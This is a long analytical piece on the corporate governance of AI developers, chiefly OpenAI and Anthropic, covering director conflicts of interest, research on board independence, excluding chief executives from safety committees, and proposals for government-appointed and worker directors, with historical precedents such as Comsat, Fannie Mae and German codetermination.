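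The choice of stock exchange could also affect Taylor's status. Sierra is much smaller than a bank, so even modest payments to OpenAI could exceed the NYSE's limit, as the startup's did in the example. The same payments would be far below Nasdaq's limit. The amount Sierra pays OpenAI is not public.

D'Angelo's business ties had already attracted attention in 2023. Poe lets people create their own chatbots, and OpenAI announced a similar product eleven days before he voted to dismiss Altman. No evidence has emerged that this influenced his vote, but a director with a competing business invites suspicion whether he opposes or supports management.

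Directors can handle some conflicts through recusal, which means standing aside from a decision. This works for a contract with Sierra or Nubank. It works badly for a release date or a price change, which affects every customer, because only three of the PBC's nine directors could vote if the six with conflicts stood aside. The 2025 agreement bars the chair of OpenAI's safety committee, the SSC, from the PBC's board but sets no independence test for the committee's other members. D'Angelo was one of its original members.

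### Directors and investors

Before Anthropic's IPO, holders of its preferred shares elected Yasmin Razavi to its board. She is a partner at the venture capital firm Spark Capital, which led one of Anthropic's funding rounds in 2023. Either exchange's rules would allow a board to treat her as independent, because owning shares does not disqualify a director. Campaigners who want directors to be independent of investors would not consider her independent, because investors chose her and she also has duties to the people whose money Spark manages.

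A Delaware judge considered this kind of conflict in 2013, in a case about the $60 million sale of Trados, a translation software company. Directors from venture capital firms had approved the sale. Preferred shareholders, including those firms, received about $52 million, managers about $8 million and ordinary shareholders nothing. The judge found that these directors had a conflict, because their firms gained from a quick sale while ordinary shareholders lost any chance of later growth. He still ruled that the sale was fair, because the ordinary shares were already worthless.

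A director who represents an investor can be more independent of management than her colleagues are, because managers did not choose her. Razavi has probably lost some of this independence, because since the IPO she would need the co-founders' support to keep her seat.

Investors in OpenAI cannot appoint directors but can remove them with two thirds of the PBC's shareholder votes. Shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Not For Private Gain warned that investors could remove directors who put the mission first. This would be difficult if the Foundation objected. It held 26% of the shares in October 2025, so if each share carried one vote, about 90% of the other shares would have to support the removal.

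### One person on two boards

Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the PBC's board. This creates a conflict even for a director with no outside business, because she owes duties to two organisations whose interests may differ.

The leading Delaware case is *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983). Signal owned just over half of UOP and wanted to buy the rest. Two people who sat on both boards used UOP's information to prepare a study for Signal, and the study concluded that any price up to $24 a share would be good for Signal. They did not show it to UOP's independent directors, who agreed to $21. The Delaware Supreme Court ruled that a person who sits on two boards owes each company full loyalty, however difficult it is to serve both.

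The same problem could arise when the Foundation negotiates with the PBC. Under the agreement with the California Attorney General, the PBC must give the Foundation the staff and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides, and most of its members also have a duty to the company that would bear the cost. They would face a similar conflict when deciding whether to remove a PBC director, who would usually be a colleague on both boards or one of themselves. Not For Private Gain argued in 2025 that the Foundation's power over appointments is "effectively meaningless" if the shared directors are loyal mainly to the company.

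The rule that only the mission counts in safety and security decisions reduces this conflict, but directors still have to decide which questions it covers. Lobbying against a safety law, for example, might count as ordinary business, in which the PBC's directors can weigh shareholders' returns.

The restructuring agreements also require directors who serve on both boards to take annual training on their two sets of duties. The PBC's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training, so an officer of the company helps teach directors when to put the Foundation first. Kolter and Christiano do not need it because they sit only on the Foundation's board, but they hold just two of its eleven votes.

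Bret Taylor chairs the boards of both OpenAI's nonprofit Foundation and its public benefit corporation (PBC). In May 2026, testifying in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, he said that the PBC "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization", according to Not For Private Gain. This suggests that he sees safety as the PBC's job, although the question was about research staff and he may not have meant to describe the Foundation's oversight. He did not mention that the Foundation's safety committee can halt a release.

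Shared directors have the advantage of knowing about the company's plans, budget and disputes, and parent companies often put their own directors on subsidiaries' boards for this reason. The practice is easier to defend when the parent owns the whole subsidiary, because no other shareholders have competing claims, but OpenAI Group has many other shareholders.

Fully separate boards would not remove the Foundation's financial interest. Its stake in the PBC is worth close to $200 billion, and it will receive more shares if the PBC's shares rise at least tenfold in value within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this interest could bias the SSC towards faster releases. Christiano and Kolter do not own the stake, but it pays for the Foundation's charitable work, which they also oversee.

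### Do independent directors improve oversight?

The evidence for independent directors is strongest on accounting and the dismissal of chief executives. *An Empirical Analysis of the Relation Between the Board of Director Composition and Financial Statement Fraud* (Beasley, 1996) compared 75 companies that had committed accounting fraud with 75 similar companies that had not. Outside directors held about 50% of board seats at the fraudulent companies and 65% at the others. *Outside Directors and CEO Turnover* (Weisbach, 1988) studied 367 US companies and found that boards with at least 60% outside directors were more likely to replace the chief executive after poor results. Agrawal and Chadha, however, found no benefit from an independent board in their study of corrected earnings.

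Independent boards do not seem to make companies more profitable. Bhagat and Black (2002), in *The Non-Correlation Between Board Independence and Long-Term Firm Performance*, followed 934 large US companies. Unprofitable companies tended to add independent directors, but their results did not improve afterwards.

One explanation is that many formally independent directors have social ties to the chief executive. *It Pays to Have Friends* (Hwang and Kim, 2009) examined such ties, including having attended the same university, at the 100 largest US companies. On the usual definition, 87% of boards had an independent majority. Counting directors with social ties as not independent reduced the figure to 62%, and the boards that still had an independent majority paid their chief executives less.

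The timing of an appointment also matters. *Co-opted Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014) found that boards with a larger share of directors who joined after the chief executive took office were less likely to dismiss the chief executive for poor results and paid him or her more. Seven of the nine directors on OpenAI Group's board joined after Altman became chief executive in 2019, and D'Angelo is the only outside director who joined earlier. OpenAI is unusual, however, because an earlier board dismissed Altman, and the Foundation's directors formally choose the new members.

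These studies mostly measure benefits to shareholders, while the demands on AI developers are about harm to everyone else. *Corporate Governance in the 2007–2008 Financial Crisis* (Erkens, Hung and Matos, 2012), which examined 296 financial firms in 30 countries, is more relevant. Firms with more independent boards had worse share returns during the crisis, partly because they raised more capital by selling new shares. This cost existing shareholders money but gave creditors more protection. The finding is some evidence that independent directors will accept a cost to shareholders that makes a firm safer for others, although the firms needed the capital to survive and the directors may have been protecting the business.

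### Why managers might tell strict directors less

In *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, Adams and Ferreira (2007) model how board independence can backfire. The board in their model both advises and monitors the chief executive. If he shares what he knows, he gets better advice, but the directors also learn enough to overrule him. An independent board is more likely to overrule him, so he has more reason to withhold information. Shareholders can then do better with a friendlier board, which intervenes less but gets more information from him.

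Evidence on the effect of adding outside directors is mixed. US rules introduced after the Enron scandal forced many companies to add them, which let researchers compare these companies with those that already complied. *When Are Outside Directors Effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2010) found that performance improved where outsiders could easily learn about the business and worsened where they could not. It measured ease of learning partly by how many financial analysts followed a company and how accurate their forecasts were. AI developers probably belong in the second group, because much of what matters about an unreleased model is known only to staff.

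*Do Independent Directors Cause Improvements in Firm Transparency?* (Armstrong, Core and Guay, 2014) studied the same rules and found that affected companies disclosed more to investors afterwards. This suggests that independent directors can demand information as well as lose access to it. But investors can see whether a company publishes a forecast, whereas outsiders cannot tell when a worrying test result never reached the board.

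The agreement with the California Attorney General gives the SSC's chair a right to the information the PBC's board receives, including anything extra about safety. This protects him if managers brief the PBC's directors and leave him out, but not if they withhold information from both boards. Adams and Ferreira's theory therefore strengthens the case for staff who answer to the board and for a direct line from employees to directors. It is also a reason to be careful about choosing strict directors.

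### What directors with ties know

People with ties to a company often understand its business better than independent directors. *Board Expertise: Do Directors from Related Industries Help Bridge the Information Gap?* (Dass, Kini and colleagues, 2014) examined directors who worked in industries that supplied a company's industry or bought from it. Companies with such directors tended to perform better, especially where outsiders found the business hard to understand. Vince and Taylor can tell OpenAI's other directors how a bank checks an AI agent before trusting it, or how a chatbot fails with real customers.

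Some of this knowledge does not depend on a current tie. Vince was chief risk officer at Goldman Sachs before he ran BNY, and he would know as much about managing risk if BNY bought its AI elsewhere. A board can also consult customers without giving them votes, or keep directors with ties off the committee that reviews safety.

A complete ban on customers as directors would have the drawback of excluding many serving chief executives, because so many large companies now buy from OpenAI. Retired executives, academics and former officials would still be eligible. Three of OpenAI's current directors, Paul Nakasone, Sue Desmond-Hellmann and Nicole Seligman, come from these groups, and none of them is on Not For Private Gain's list of six.

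## The case for keeping the chief executive out of safety oversight

Even an expert director with no business ties may hesitate to criticise a chief executive who is in the room. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision on whether a model is safe enough to release. A committee of directors then oversees that decision. If the chief executive also sat on the committee, he would be voting on whether his own decision was sound.

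### Why the person who decides should not also review

The chief executive has usually committed to a release by the time directors review it, having approved the budget, set a date and perhaps told customers what to expect. Voting for a delay would mean admitting a mistake.

People tend to put off admitting their mistakes. In *Escalation at the Credit Window* (1997), Staw, Barsade and Koput followed 132 Californian banks for nine years. Banks set aside more money for bad loans, and wrote more of them off, after senior managers left. One explanation is that the new managers could write off a loan without admitting a mistake of their own. Troubled banks may also be more likely to replace their managers, so the study does not establish the cause.

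The chief executive's presence can also make other people less candid, even when everyone acts in good faith. An engineer who thinks a test was too short would have to say so in front of the person who controls her pay and promotion. Directors may soften their questions because they have to work with the chief executive on everything else.

Keeping the chief executive off the safety committee makes it easier to establish afterwards who objected to a release and who went ahead with it. One argument for including him is that he would share responsibility for the committee's warnings and could not later claim that he had never heard them, but he can hear them without having a vote.

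### How OpenAI's committee changed in 2024

OpenAI had a check on its chief executive's release decisions before it had a safety committee. Its first safety framework, published in December 2023, let the company's leadership make decisions and the board reverse them, ETV Bharat reported. An internal Safety Advisory Group sent its reports to both at the same time, but the chief executive appointed the group's members for one-year terms, according to *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*. When Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, he joined the body that could reverse his decisions.

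In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI, where they had led the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. The company dissolved the team. Leike accused OpenAI of neglecting "safety culture and processes" in favour of "shiny products" (Morris, 2024, *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*).

Less than ten days after dissolving the team, OpenAI announced the SSC. Morris reported that Altman would lead it, but OpenAI named Bret Taylor as chair and Altman as one of three other directors. Five senior technical employees also joined, so six of the nine members worked for OpenAI, with Altman the most senior. The company did not say whether the five employees could vote. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and its first task was a 90-day review of OpenAI's safety processes.

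Two days before OpenAI announced its new safety committee, the former directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley argued in The Economist that self-governance could not reliably withstand the pressure of profit. Kyle Wiggers of TechCrunch criticised the committee itself in *OpenAI's new safety committee is made up of all insiders* (2024). Leike left before the committee existed and complained about the company's priorities, but Morris thought his complaint could bring scrutiny to Altman's role. In July five US senators wrote to Altman with questions about OpenAI's safety commitments.

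OpenAI announced the results of the review on 16 September. The SSC would become an "independent Board oversight committee" chaired by Zico Kolter, with Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman as the other members (*An update on our safety & security practices*, 2024). OpenAI did not list Altman, Taylor or the five employees as members, and it did not explain why.

The committee also gained the authority to approve OpenAI's safety framework for model launches, and it would receive regular reports on tests before release and monitoring afterwards. It would oversee launches "along with the full board", with the power to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. The wording left it unclear whether the committee could delay a release if the full board disagreed. The restructuring agreements of October 2025 gave the committee explicit power to halt releases.

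The board could already reverse release decisions under the 2023 framework, so the main change was that a group without the chief executive now shared this power. *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board* (Morris, 2024) describes the change as "seemingly" a response to concerns about conflicts of interest. In *Sam Altman departs OpenAI's safety committee* (2024), Wiggers saw little to suggest that the new committee would make difficult decisions that seriously affected the company's commercial plans. Changing the membership could not answer this criticism, which was about whether the remaining directors would use their power.

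### Four degrees of exclusion

A company can exclude its chief executive from safety oversight to different degrees. It can leave the chief executive off the safety committee, hold some of the committee's meetings without them, leave them off the board altogether, or give them no say in choosing the committee's members. A company can adopt a later measure in this list without the earlier ones.

| Does the company exclude the chief executive from... | OpenAI (Sam Altman) | Anthropic (Dario Amodei) |
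|---|---|---|
| the safety committee? | Yes, since September 2024 | Yes, as of October 2026 |
| its closed sessions? | Not stated when the committee became independent | Nasdaq requires the independent directors to meet without executives, but not the safety committee specifically |
| the board? | No, he votes on both boards | No |
| choosing its members? | No, he has one of eleven votes on the Foundation's board | Partly, because a trust without executives elects most directors |

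Committees often invite the chief executive to their meetings, so a chief executive who is not a member may still be in the room unless the committee holds closed sessions. Nasdaq requires a listed company's independent directors to meet regularly without executives, even if one shareholder controls the company. OpenAI has no such obligation while its shares are unlisted. It said in 2024 that company leadership would brief its Safety and Security Committee and that the committee would have regular contact with safety staff, but it did not say whether staff would speak to the committee without executives present.

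Almost every large US company has its chief executive on the board, but German law shows that excluding the chief executive from the oversight body is workable. A German stock corporation has a management board that runs the business and a supervisory board that appoints, monitors and can dismiss the managers, and nobody may sit on both. This separation does not guarantee good oversight. The payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion was missing, even though none of its executives had sat on its supervisory board.

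A chief executive who helps choose a committee's members can influence it without attending its meetings. *CEO Involvement in the Selection of New Board Members* (Shivdasani and Yermack, 1999) found that companies appointed fewer independent directors, and more with conflicts of interest, when the chief executive sat on the nominating committee or there was no such committee. *CEO Involvement in Selecting Board Members, Audit Committee Effectiveness, and Restatements* (Carcello, Neal and colleagues, 2011) found that companies with independent, expert audit committees had to correct their accounts less often, but this advantage disappeared if the chief executive had been involved in choosing directors. This suggests that keeping the chief executive out of choosing members is at least as important as keeping him out of meetings.

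Anthropic does better than OpenAI on this measure. Its safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, according to Reuters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elected both, and Amodei could not remove them even with the other founders' support. The founders control three other seats, and he has one of seven votes on how they use that control, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. His sister Daniela Amodei sits on the nominating committee, which can block the trust's fourth director. The trust cannot dismiss him directly and would have to rely on the directors to do so, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*

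### Amodei's role in Anthropic's safety decisions

Under the certificate in force before Anthropic listed its shares, Amodei could break a tied board vote. According to loops, this power applied only if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the matter. Altman is not known to have the same power at OpenAI.

Dario Amodei's extra vote was important because one of the trust's four seats was vacant. If the trust's three directors had voted to delay a model, and Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi had voted to release it, the vote would have been tied three to three, and Dario Amodei's extra vote would have released the model. If the trust had filled its fourth seat with someone who agreed with its other directors, they would have won four to three.

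The exception for conflicts of interest might not have helped. Amodei held about 245 million shares at the end of September, including some stock options, so he would gain a great deal if a release raised the share price. But company law does not usually treat a gain shared with all other shareholders as a conflict.

Anthropic needed a new certificate to create the founders' special share when it listed in November, and it is unclear whether that certificate kept the tie-break. It is also unclear how often the board votes on releases. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit requirement for Anthropic's management to defer to its board on releases.

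Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for managing catastrophic risks, gives the chief executive a regular role. Under the version adopted in October 2024, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, another executive, decided whether the company's safeguards were sufficient. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads the 2026 rewrite as giving the chief science officer, the chief executive, the board and the trust a veto over big advances in capability. He calls these commitments soft because Anthropic can change the policy at any time. It has done so more than once, and the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July.

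A veto for the chief executive is less worrying than a power to approve. If all four have to agree, Amodei can block a release but cannot force one through, so including him adds a safeguard. But the board and the trust may not have to agree to every release. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that they must approve a risk report when the decision to proceed rests partly on marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what other developers' models already make possible. When the company does not rely on this reasoning, the board and the trust may not need to approve, though the case for an independent reviewer is just as strong.

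The trust may be a better check on Amodei than the board, because no executive can vote in it. Anthropic says that since April 2026 the trust has been able to request an outside review of a risk report and must approve the reviewers. Anthropic must also brief the trust regularly. But Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety, and that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

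### The rule for audit committees

US law already keeps executives off the audit committee, which checks a listed company's accounts. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, committee members cannot accept any fees from the company except their pay as directors, so a salaried executive cannot serve. The rule applies even to companies with a controlling shareholder, although newly listed companies have up to a year to comply fully. Anthropic used its status as a controlled company to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee, but that status would not allow her to serve permanently on its audit committee.

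The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires chief executives to personally certify their companies' accounts, but the audit committee oversees financial reporting without them. The committee chooses and pays the outside auditor, who reports to it, and settles any disagreement between the auditor and management. It must also set up a way for employees to raise accounting concerns anonymously, and it can hire its own lawyers at the company's expense. The New York Stock Exchange requires the committee to meet separately with managers and with the auditors.

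OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee resembles an audit committee in its membership, but in September 2024 it had few of an audit committee's other features. OpenAI promised to work with outside testers, but it did not promise that the committee would choose them or receive their reports, and it did not mention an anonymous channel to the committee. OpenAI changed the committee's membership voluntarily, since no US law requires a safety committee to exclude executives.

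The evidence for removing every insider from an audit committee is weaker than the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's requirement to do so suggests. *Audit Committee, Board of Director Characteristics, and Earnings Management* (2002), April Klein's study of large US companies in the early 1990s, before the act, found that companies were more likely to show signs of manipulated earnings if independent directors were a minority on the audit committee. It found no significant further benefit from a committee made up entirely of independent directors. These results support the objection to OpenAI's first safety committee, most of whose members were employees, more strongly than they support removing a single executive.

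Auditors compare a company's accounts with detailed standards that other companies also follow. A safety committee has to judge an unreleased model without such standards, so it depends more on explanations from the people who built it.

### Would the committee know less without him?

A committee that excludes the chief executive loses a member who knows why the company made its choices. It may delay a model over a risk that he could have shown to be minor. He may also hear the directors' concerns late and in garbled form. *Firm Performance and Board Committee Structure* (Klein, 1998) found that companies tended to perform better with more inside directors on their finance and investment committees.

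But those committees help plan the business, while a safety committee checks management's decisions. The safety committee can also invite the chief executive to explain a release and answer questions, then ask him to leave before discussing it. It loses only what he would have said during that discussion, and he could still answer follow-up questions in writing.

A board can also depend too heavily on the chief executive for information. *Home Alone* (Zorn, Shropshire and colleagues, 2017) found that large US companies where the chief executive was the only executive on the board paid him more, were more likely to commit financial misconduct and performed worse than companies with more insiders on the board. This is an association, but one plausible reason is that the other directors had nobody else inside the company to check his account against. Altman is likewise the only executive on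 either of OpenAI's boards. On this evidence, the SSC would gain more from hearing from other employees privately than from having Altman back.

Private conversations are useful only if employees feel free to be honest. In October 2026, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed wrote to the SSC and two other oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni said the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI said it dismissed them for breaking its rules on sensitive information and "not for raising safety concerns or speaking out", according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. The researchers dispute this and have an interest in their own account. Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, other employees may have become more cautious, and the committee would find it hard to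 detect concerns that nobody raised.

### When exclusion is only nominal

Altman no longer sits on the SSC, but he manages the people who inform it and votes on the board it belongs to. Boards can usually replace a committee's members by majority vote. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's safety rules, the *Preparedness Framework*, leadership can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, and the SSC "provides oversight of these decisions". That wording does not require the committee to approve a model before release, so a release can go ahead if the directors are badly informed or fail to act.

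The chief executive's vote on the committee would sometimes make no difference. If a committee of four needs a simple majority to delay a model, three members must vote for the delay. Three votes are still enough if the chief executive joins as a fifth member and votes for release. Adding him to a committee of five, however, raises the number of votes needed from three to four. The main benefit of excluding him may therefore be that the other members can speak and listen more freely, which depends on whether he and his deputies leave the room.

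Outsiders cannot currently check how independent OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is from management. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". OpenAI could publish how often the SSC meets without executives, whether safety staff can speak to it without their managers, and whether chief executive Sam Altman votes on its membership. Publishing this would reveal nothing about unreleased models.

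## The case for public-interest and government-appointed directors

The fourth demand is that some directors come from the government or another body that represents people outside the company. Even a board of independent experts that excluded the chief executive would still be chosen by people in or close to the company. The OpenAI Foundation's directors choose their own successors. At Anthropic, the founders fill three seats and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a private body whose trustees also choose their successors, fills the rest. Voters have no say in either process, even indirectly.

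### Four ways to represent the public

A government-appointed director is a full board member chosen by a president, minister or agency. A public-interest director has the same vote but is chosen by a body outside government, such as a charity or a trust. Employees elect worker directors, and trade unions often nominate some of the candidates. A veto share, or golden share, is a single share that lets the government block certain decisions without appointing a director.

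A director's accountability depends on who appoints them. Paul Christiano has held a government post alongside his OpenAI seat, but he is not a government-appointed director, because the Foundation's directors chose him. The May 2024 petition asked for directors with a background in civil society, but that background does not make a director answerable to anyone outside the company.

### What politicians and companies have proposed

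The most detailed plan is Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. It would make companies with more than $200 million a year in AI revenue issue new shares to give the US Treasury half of their equity. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100, which would halve every existing owner's percentage. The OpenAI Foundation's 26% would become 13%.

A new Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote the Treasury's shares. The President would appoint its seven members, with the Senate's consent, from lists submitted by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House. One would represent labour and another public safety or national security. Others would need experience in AI, privacy or managing public funds. No more than four could belong to the same party, and none could take a job at an AI company for five years after leaving.

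The commission would have to put as many directors on each board as its shares allow, but the bill does not fix a number. Under the usual voting method, a shareholder with half of the votes is not guaranteed any seats, because the other owners can cast just as many. Under cumulative voting, which lets shareholders concentrate their votes on a few candidates, half of the votes would guarantee four seats on a nine-member board.

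The effects on companies with unusual structures would be stranger. The Treasury would receive half of every class of share, including the class through which Anthropic's trust elects directors. Commissioners and trustees would then have equal votes on those seats, so neither group could fill them alone. Another clause would bar directors of an AI company from sitting on the board of any organisation that is not an AI company. Read literally, it would force Robin Vince and David Vélez to choose between OpenAI and their banks, and would probably stop the same people from sitting on the boards of both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group.

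The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it by early January 2027. Semafor's *Sam Altman goes to the Hill as OpenAI preps policy framework*, published as the idea was gaining attention, described a large equity grab as unlikely.

OpenAI has considered giving the US government a 5% stake in the company, but without the board seats that Sanders wants (Chivers, 2026, *OpenAI considers giving US government 5% stake*). The Financial Times reported that other leading developers would also contribute 5% each to a fund resembling Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil revenue. Reuters could not verify the report, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake, say reports*. The talks were at a very early stage, and any deal would need congressional approval (Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*).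 President Trump has also spoken of "partnerships" in which the government would share AI companies' profits, according to *AI Brought to You by the Feds*, from the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank.

Senator Elizabeth Warren's Accountable Capitalism Act, first introduced in 2018, would let employees elect at least 40% of the directors of any US company with more than $1 billion in revenue. The bill would cover the leading AI developers, though it was not written with AI in mind.

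### Why the public might want a vote

*AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) starts from Altman's remark that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it. Austin objects that nobody elected him to make that trade.

An alignment researcher can estimate how likely a model is to help someone attack a hospital's computers, but she has no special authority to decide how many such attacks a useful product is worth. Neither does an independent director with a spotless record. The people who would suffer the attacks have a claim to take part in that decision, but company law gives them neither a vote nor the right to sue. This is a better argument for public directors than a complaint about Altman's judgement.

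Austin cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction to put safeguards in place. The poll shows demand for outside control, but people can want regulation without wanting officials on company boards.

A seat might also give the government earlier information. Regulators usually see what a company submits to them, whereas directors see plans and budgets before they are final. Business Standard reported that in June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to delay the wide release of GPT-5.6, and a government order led Anthropic to suspend access to its most advanced models. A government director could have raised the same concerns months earlier. But these events suggest that a government doesn't need a seat to stop a release.

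The case for worker directors at AI developers also rests on information, since employees run the tests and notice the shortcuts. But OpenAI's staff, many of whom stood to sell shares, overwhelmingly backed Altman in November 2023. Directors they had elected would have been unlikely to vote to dismiss him.

### Government directors in American companies

The United States has put government directors on the boards of private companies since the early republic, nearly always as a minority.

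| Company | Government directors | All directors |
|---|---|---|
| Second Bank of the United States (chartered 1816) | 5 | 25 |
| Union Pacific Railroad (from 1864) | 5 | 20 |
| Comsat (from 1962) | 3 | 15 |
| Fannie Mae (as of 2004) | 5 | 18 |

The Second Bank of the United States held the federal government's deposits. According to Hammond (1947), its five government directors could not sit on the board of any other bank, and two of its three presidents, William Jones and Nicholas Biddle, were chosen from among them. Biddle later led the bank's fight against President Andrew Jackson, so being appointed by the government did not make him loyal to it.

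Other government directors did monitor the bank for the President. In 1833 Jackson told them to examine its spending on printing, which he suspected of paying for political propaganda, and they responded in the *Report of the Government Directors of the Bank of the United States*. But management could bypass them. Jackson's Treasury secretary, Roger Taney, complained to Congress that a small committee made loans without most directors' knowledge, and that the bank had arranged this to hide its business from government officers. The Newbern Sentinel, a North Carolina newspaper, printed the charge that December. Taney was defending Jackson's decision to withdraw the government's deposits, so he had every reason to interpret the bank's conduct as unfavorably as possible.

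Congress gave Union Pacific's government directors better tools. An 1864 law required at least one of them to sit on every committee, barred them from owning shares in the railroad, and had them report to the Secretary of the Interior. The directors still did not prevent one of the century's largest corporate scandals. Trombley, a researcher at Illinois State University, describes how the railroad's controlling shareholders awarded overpriced contracts to a construction company they also controlled, at the expense of minority shareholders and the government, which had guaranteed some of the railroad's bonds. One government director, Congressman James Brooks, obtained shares in that construction company, Crédit Mobilier, through his son-in-law. The House censured him in 1873.

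Comsat, which Congress created to run a satellite communications network, is closer to an AI developer because the government wanted a private company to build a strategic technology. *Creation of a Communications Satellite Corporation*, part of the 1962 act, made Comsat a for-profit corporation under ordinary District of Columbia company law and specified that it was not a government agency. President Kennedy told its founding directors that they were not federal officers but would need to keep in close contact with federal agencies (Kennedy, 1962, *Letter to the Incorporators of the Communications Satellite Corporation*), which left the role of the government's appointees unclear.

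The President later chose three directors with the Senate's consent, an arrangement that Congress kept in *Public Law 91-3* when it revised the board in 1969. Telephone and telegraph companies elected six and other shareholders elected six, according to a White House (1975) press release, which also announced that the President was reappointing Frederic Donner, a former chairman of General Motors. A retired industrialist might make an excellent director but is a strange choice to represent people whom other shareholders had left out.

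### Whom an appointed director serves

A director's legal duties do not depend on who chose her. Delaware judges have held that a director elected by one class of shareholders owes her loyalty to the corporation and all its shareholders, with no special duty to that class. The same would apply if the government held the shares. In an ordinary company, such a director could argue that a dangerous release would ruin the company's reputation, but she could not vote against a lawful and profitable release solely to protect outsiders. She also could not normally pass confidential papers to the agency that appointed her unless the company agreed or a statute required it, as the statute governing Union Pacific did.

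Government-appointed directors have sided with shareholders against taxpayers because they believed the law required it, according to Senate Banking Committee testimony by Richard Carnell, a law professor and former Treasury official (Carnell, 2004). His example was Freddie Mac, which, like Fannie Mae, was chartered by Congress to support the mortgage market. In 1988 its entire board consisted of three federal regulators appointed by the President. Freddie wanted Congress to let anyone buy its preferred shares, and their price had more than doubled in anticipation. Senator William Proxmire offered to allow this if Freddie paid a fee towards the cost of rescuing failed savings institutions. Freddie's managers persuaded the three regulators that their fiduciary duties compelled them to oppose the plan.

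Fannie Mae's government directors also came to see their position much as other directors would. In 2001 the regulator proposed stricter governance rules, and all five of President Bush's appointees asked it to withdraw them, complaining that the rules would expose them to more personal liability than any previous president's appointees had faced (Ashe, Bordonaro, Harvey and colleagues, 2001, *Proposed Corporate Governance Regulations*). The rules may have been unfair to directors, but by 2006 the chairman of the US Senate Banking Committee described Fannie as having fraudulent accounting and "failed corporate governance". Carnell thought that presidents had used these seats mainly as "political plums" and wanted to abolish them, which Congress did in 2008. Carnell also pointed out that the regulator had missed the accounting problems despite having examiners at both companies year-round,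 so replacing government directors with ordinary supervision does not guarantee better results.

The conflict would be smaller at OpenAI or Anthropic, whose directors must already weigh a public purpose against profit. A government appointee there could vote to delay a dangerous model without breaching any duty. The other directors could do the same, so her appointment would give the board no new legal power.

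Sanders's bill would deal with the conflict by overriding company law. Directors who represent the fund would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, and nobody could sue them for putting these goals ahead of profit. But the bill doesn't rank the goals, so a director would be equally protected whether they voted to release a model to keep the company solvent or to delay it to protect the public. The commission would publish its shareholder votes every quarter and a report on its positions every year, leaving out confidential information. The public would therefore learn little about how the fund's directors voted on an unreleased model.

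### Worker directors in Germany

Germany provides much better evidence than the American cases, because its law has put thousands of worker directors on company boards. In companies with more than 2,000 employees, workers hold half the seats on the supervisory board, but the chair, whom shareholders can choose, breaks ties. In companies with 500 to 2,000 employees, workers generally hold a third of the seats. Worker directors owe the company the same duties as other directors.

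The effects of worker directors seem modest. In *Labor in the Boardroom*, Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2021) compared stock corporations founded shortly before and after a 1994 reform, which ended the requirement that workers hold a third of board seats for new companies but kept it for existing ones. They found no effect on wages, and if anything the companies with worker directors invested more. In *Capital, Labor, and the Firm*, Gorton and Schmid (2004) found that companies where workers held half of the seats traded at a 31% discount to those where workers held a third. The first study is stronger evidence about cause, since companies with equal representation are larger and differ in other ways, but it doesn't measure the effect of giving workers half of the seats.

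Worker directors seem to look after workers. Kim, Maug and Schneider (2018), in *Labor Representation in Governance as an Insurance Mechanism*, found that skilled employees at companies with equal worker representation on the board were better protected from layoffs when their industry declined, and accepted wages about 3% lower in exchange. An AI developer's employees are not the people most exposed to a cyberattack or an engineered disease, so this is weak evidence that worker directors would defend the public.

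Volkswagen shows that worker and government-appointed directors do not necessarily represent the wider public. Worker directors fill half of its supervisory board, and the state of Lower Saxony, which has about a fifth of the votes, appoints two more members. In 2015 the company admitted it had fitted about 11 million cars with software that cheated emissions tests. People who breathed the exhaust had no representative on the board, and the state and the workforce both had strong reasons to want the company to sell more cars.

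### Stakes and vetoes without a seat

The US government has recently preferred owning shares in companies to appointing directors. In 2025 it took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel and 15% of the rare-earths producer MP Materials. It has no director at Intel and agreed to vote with the board on most matters.

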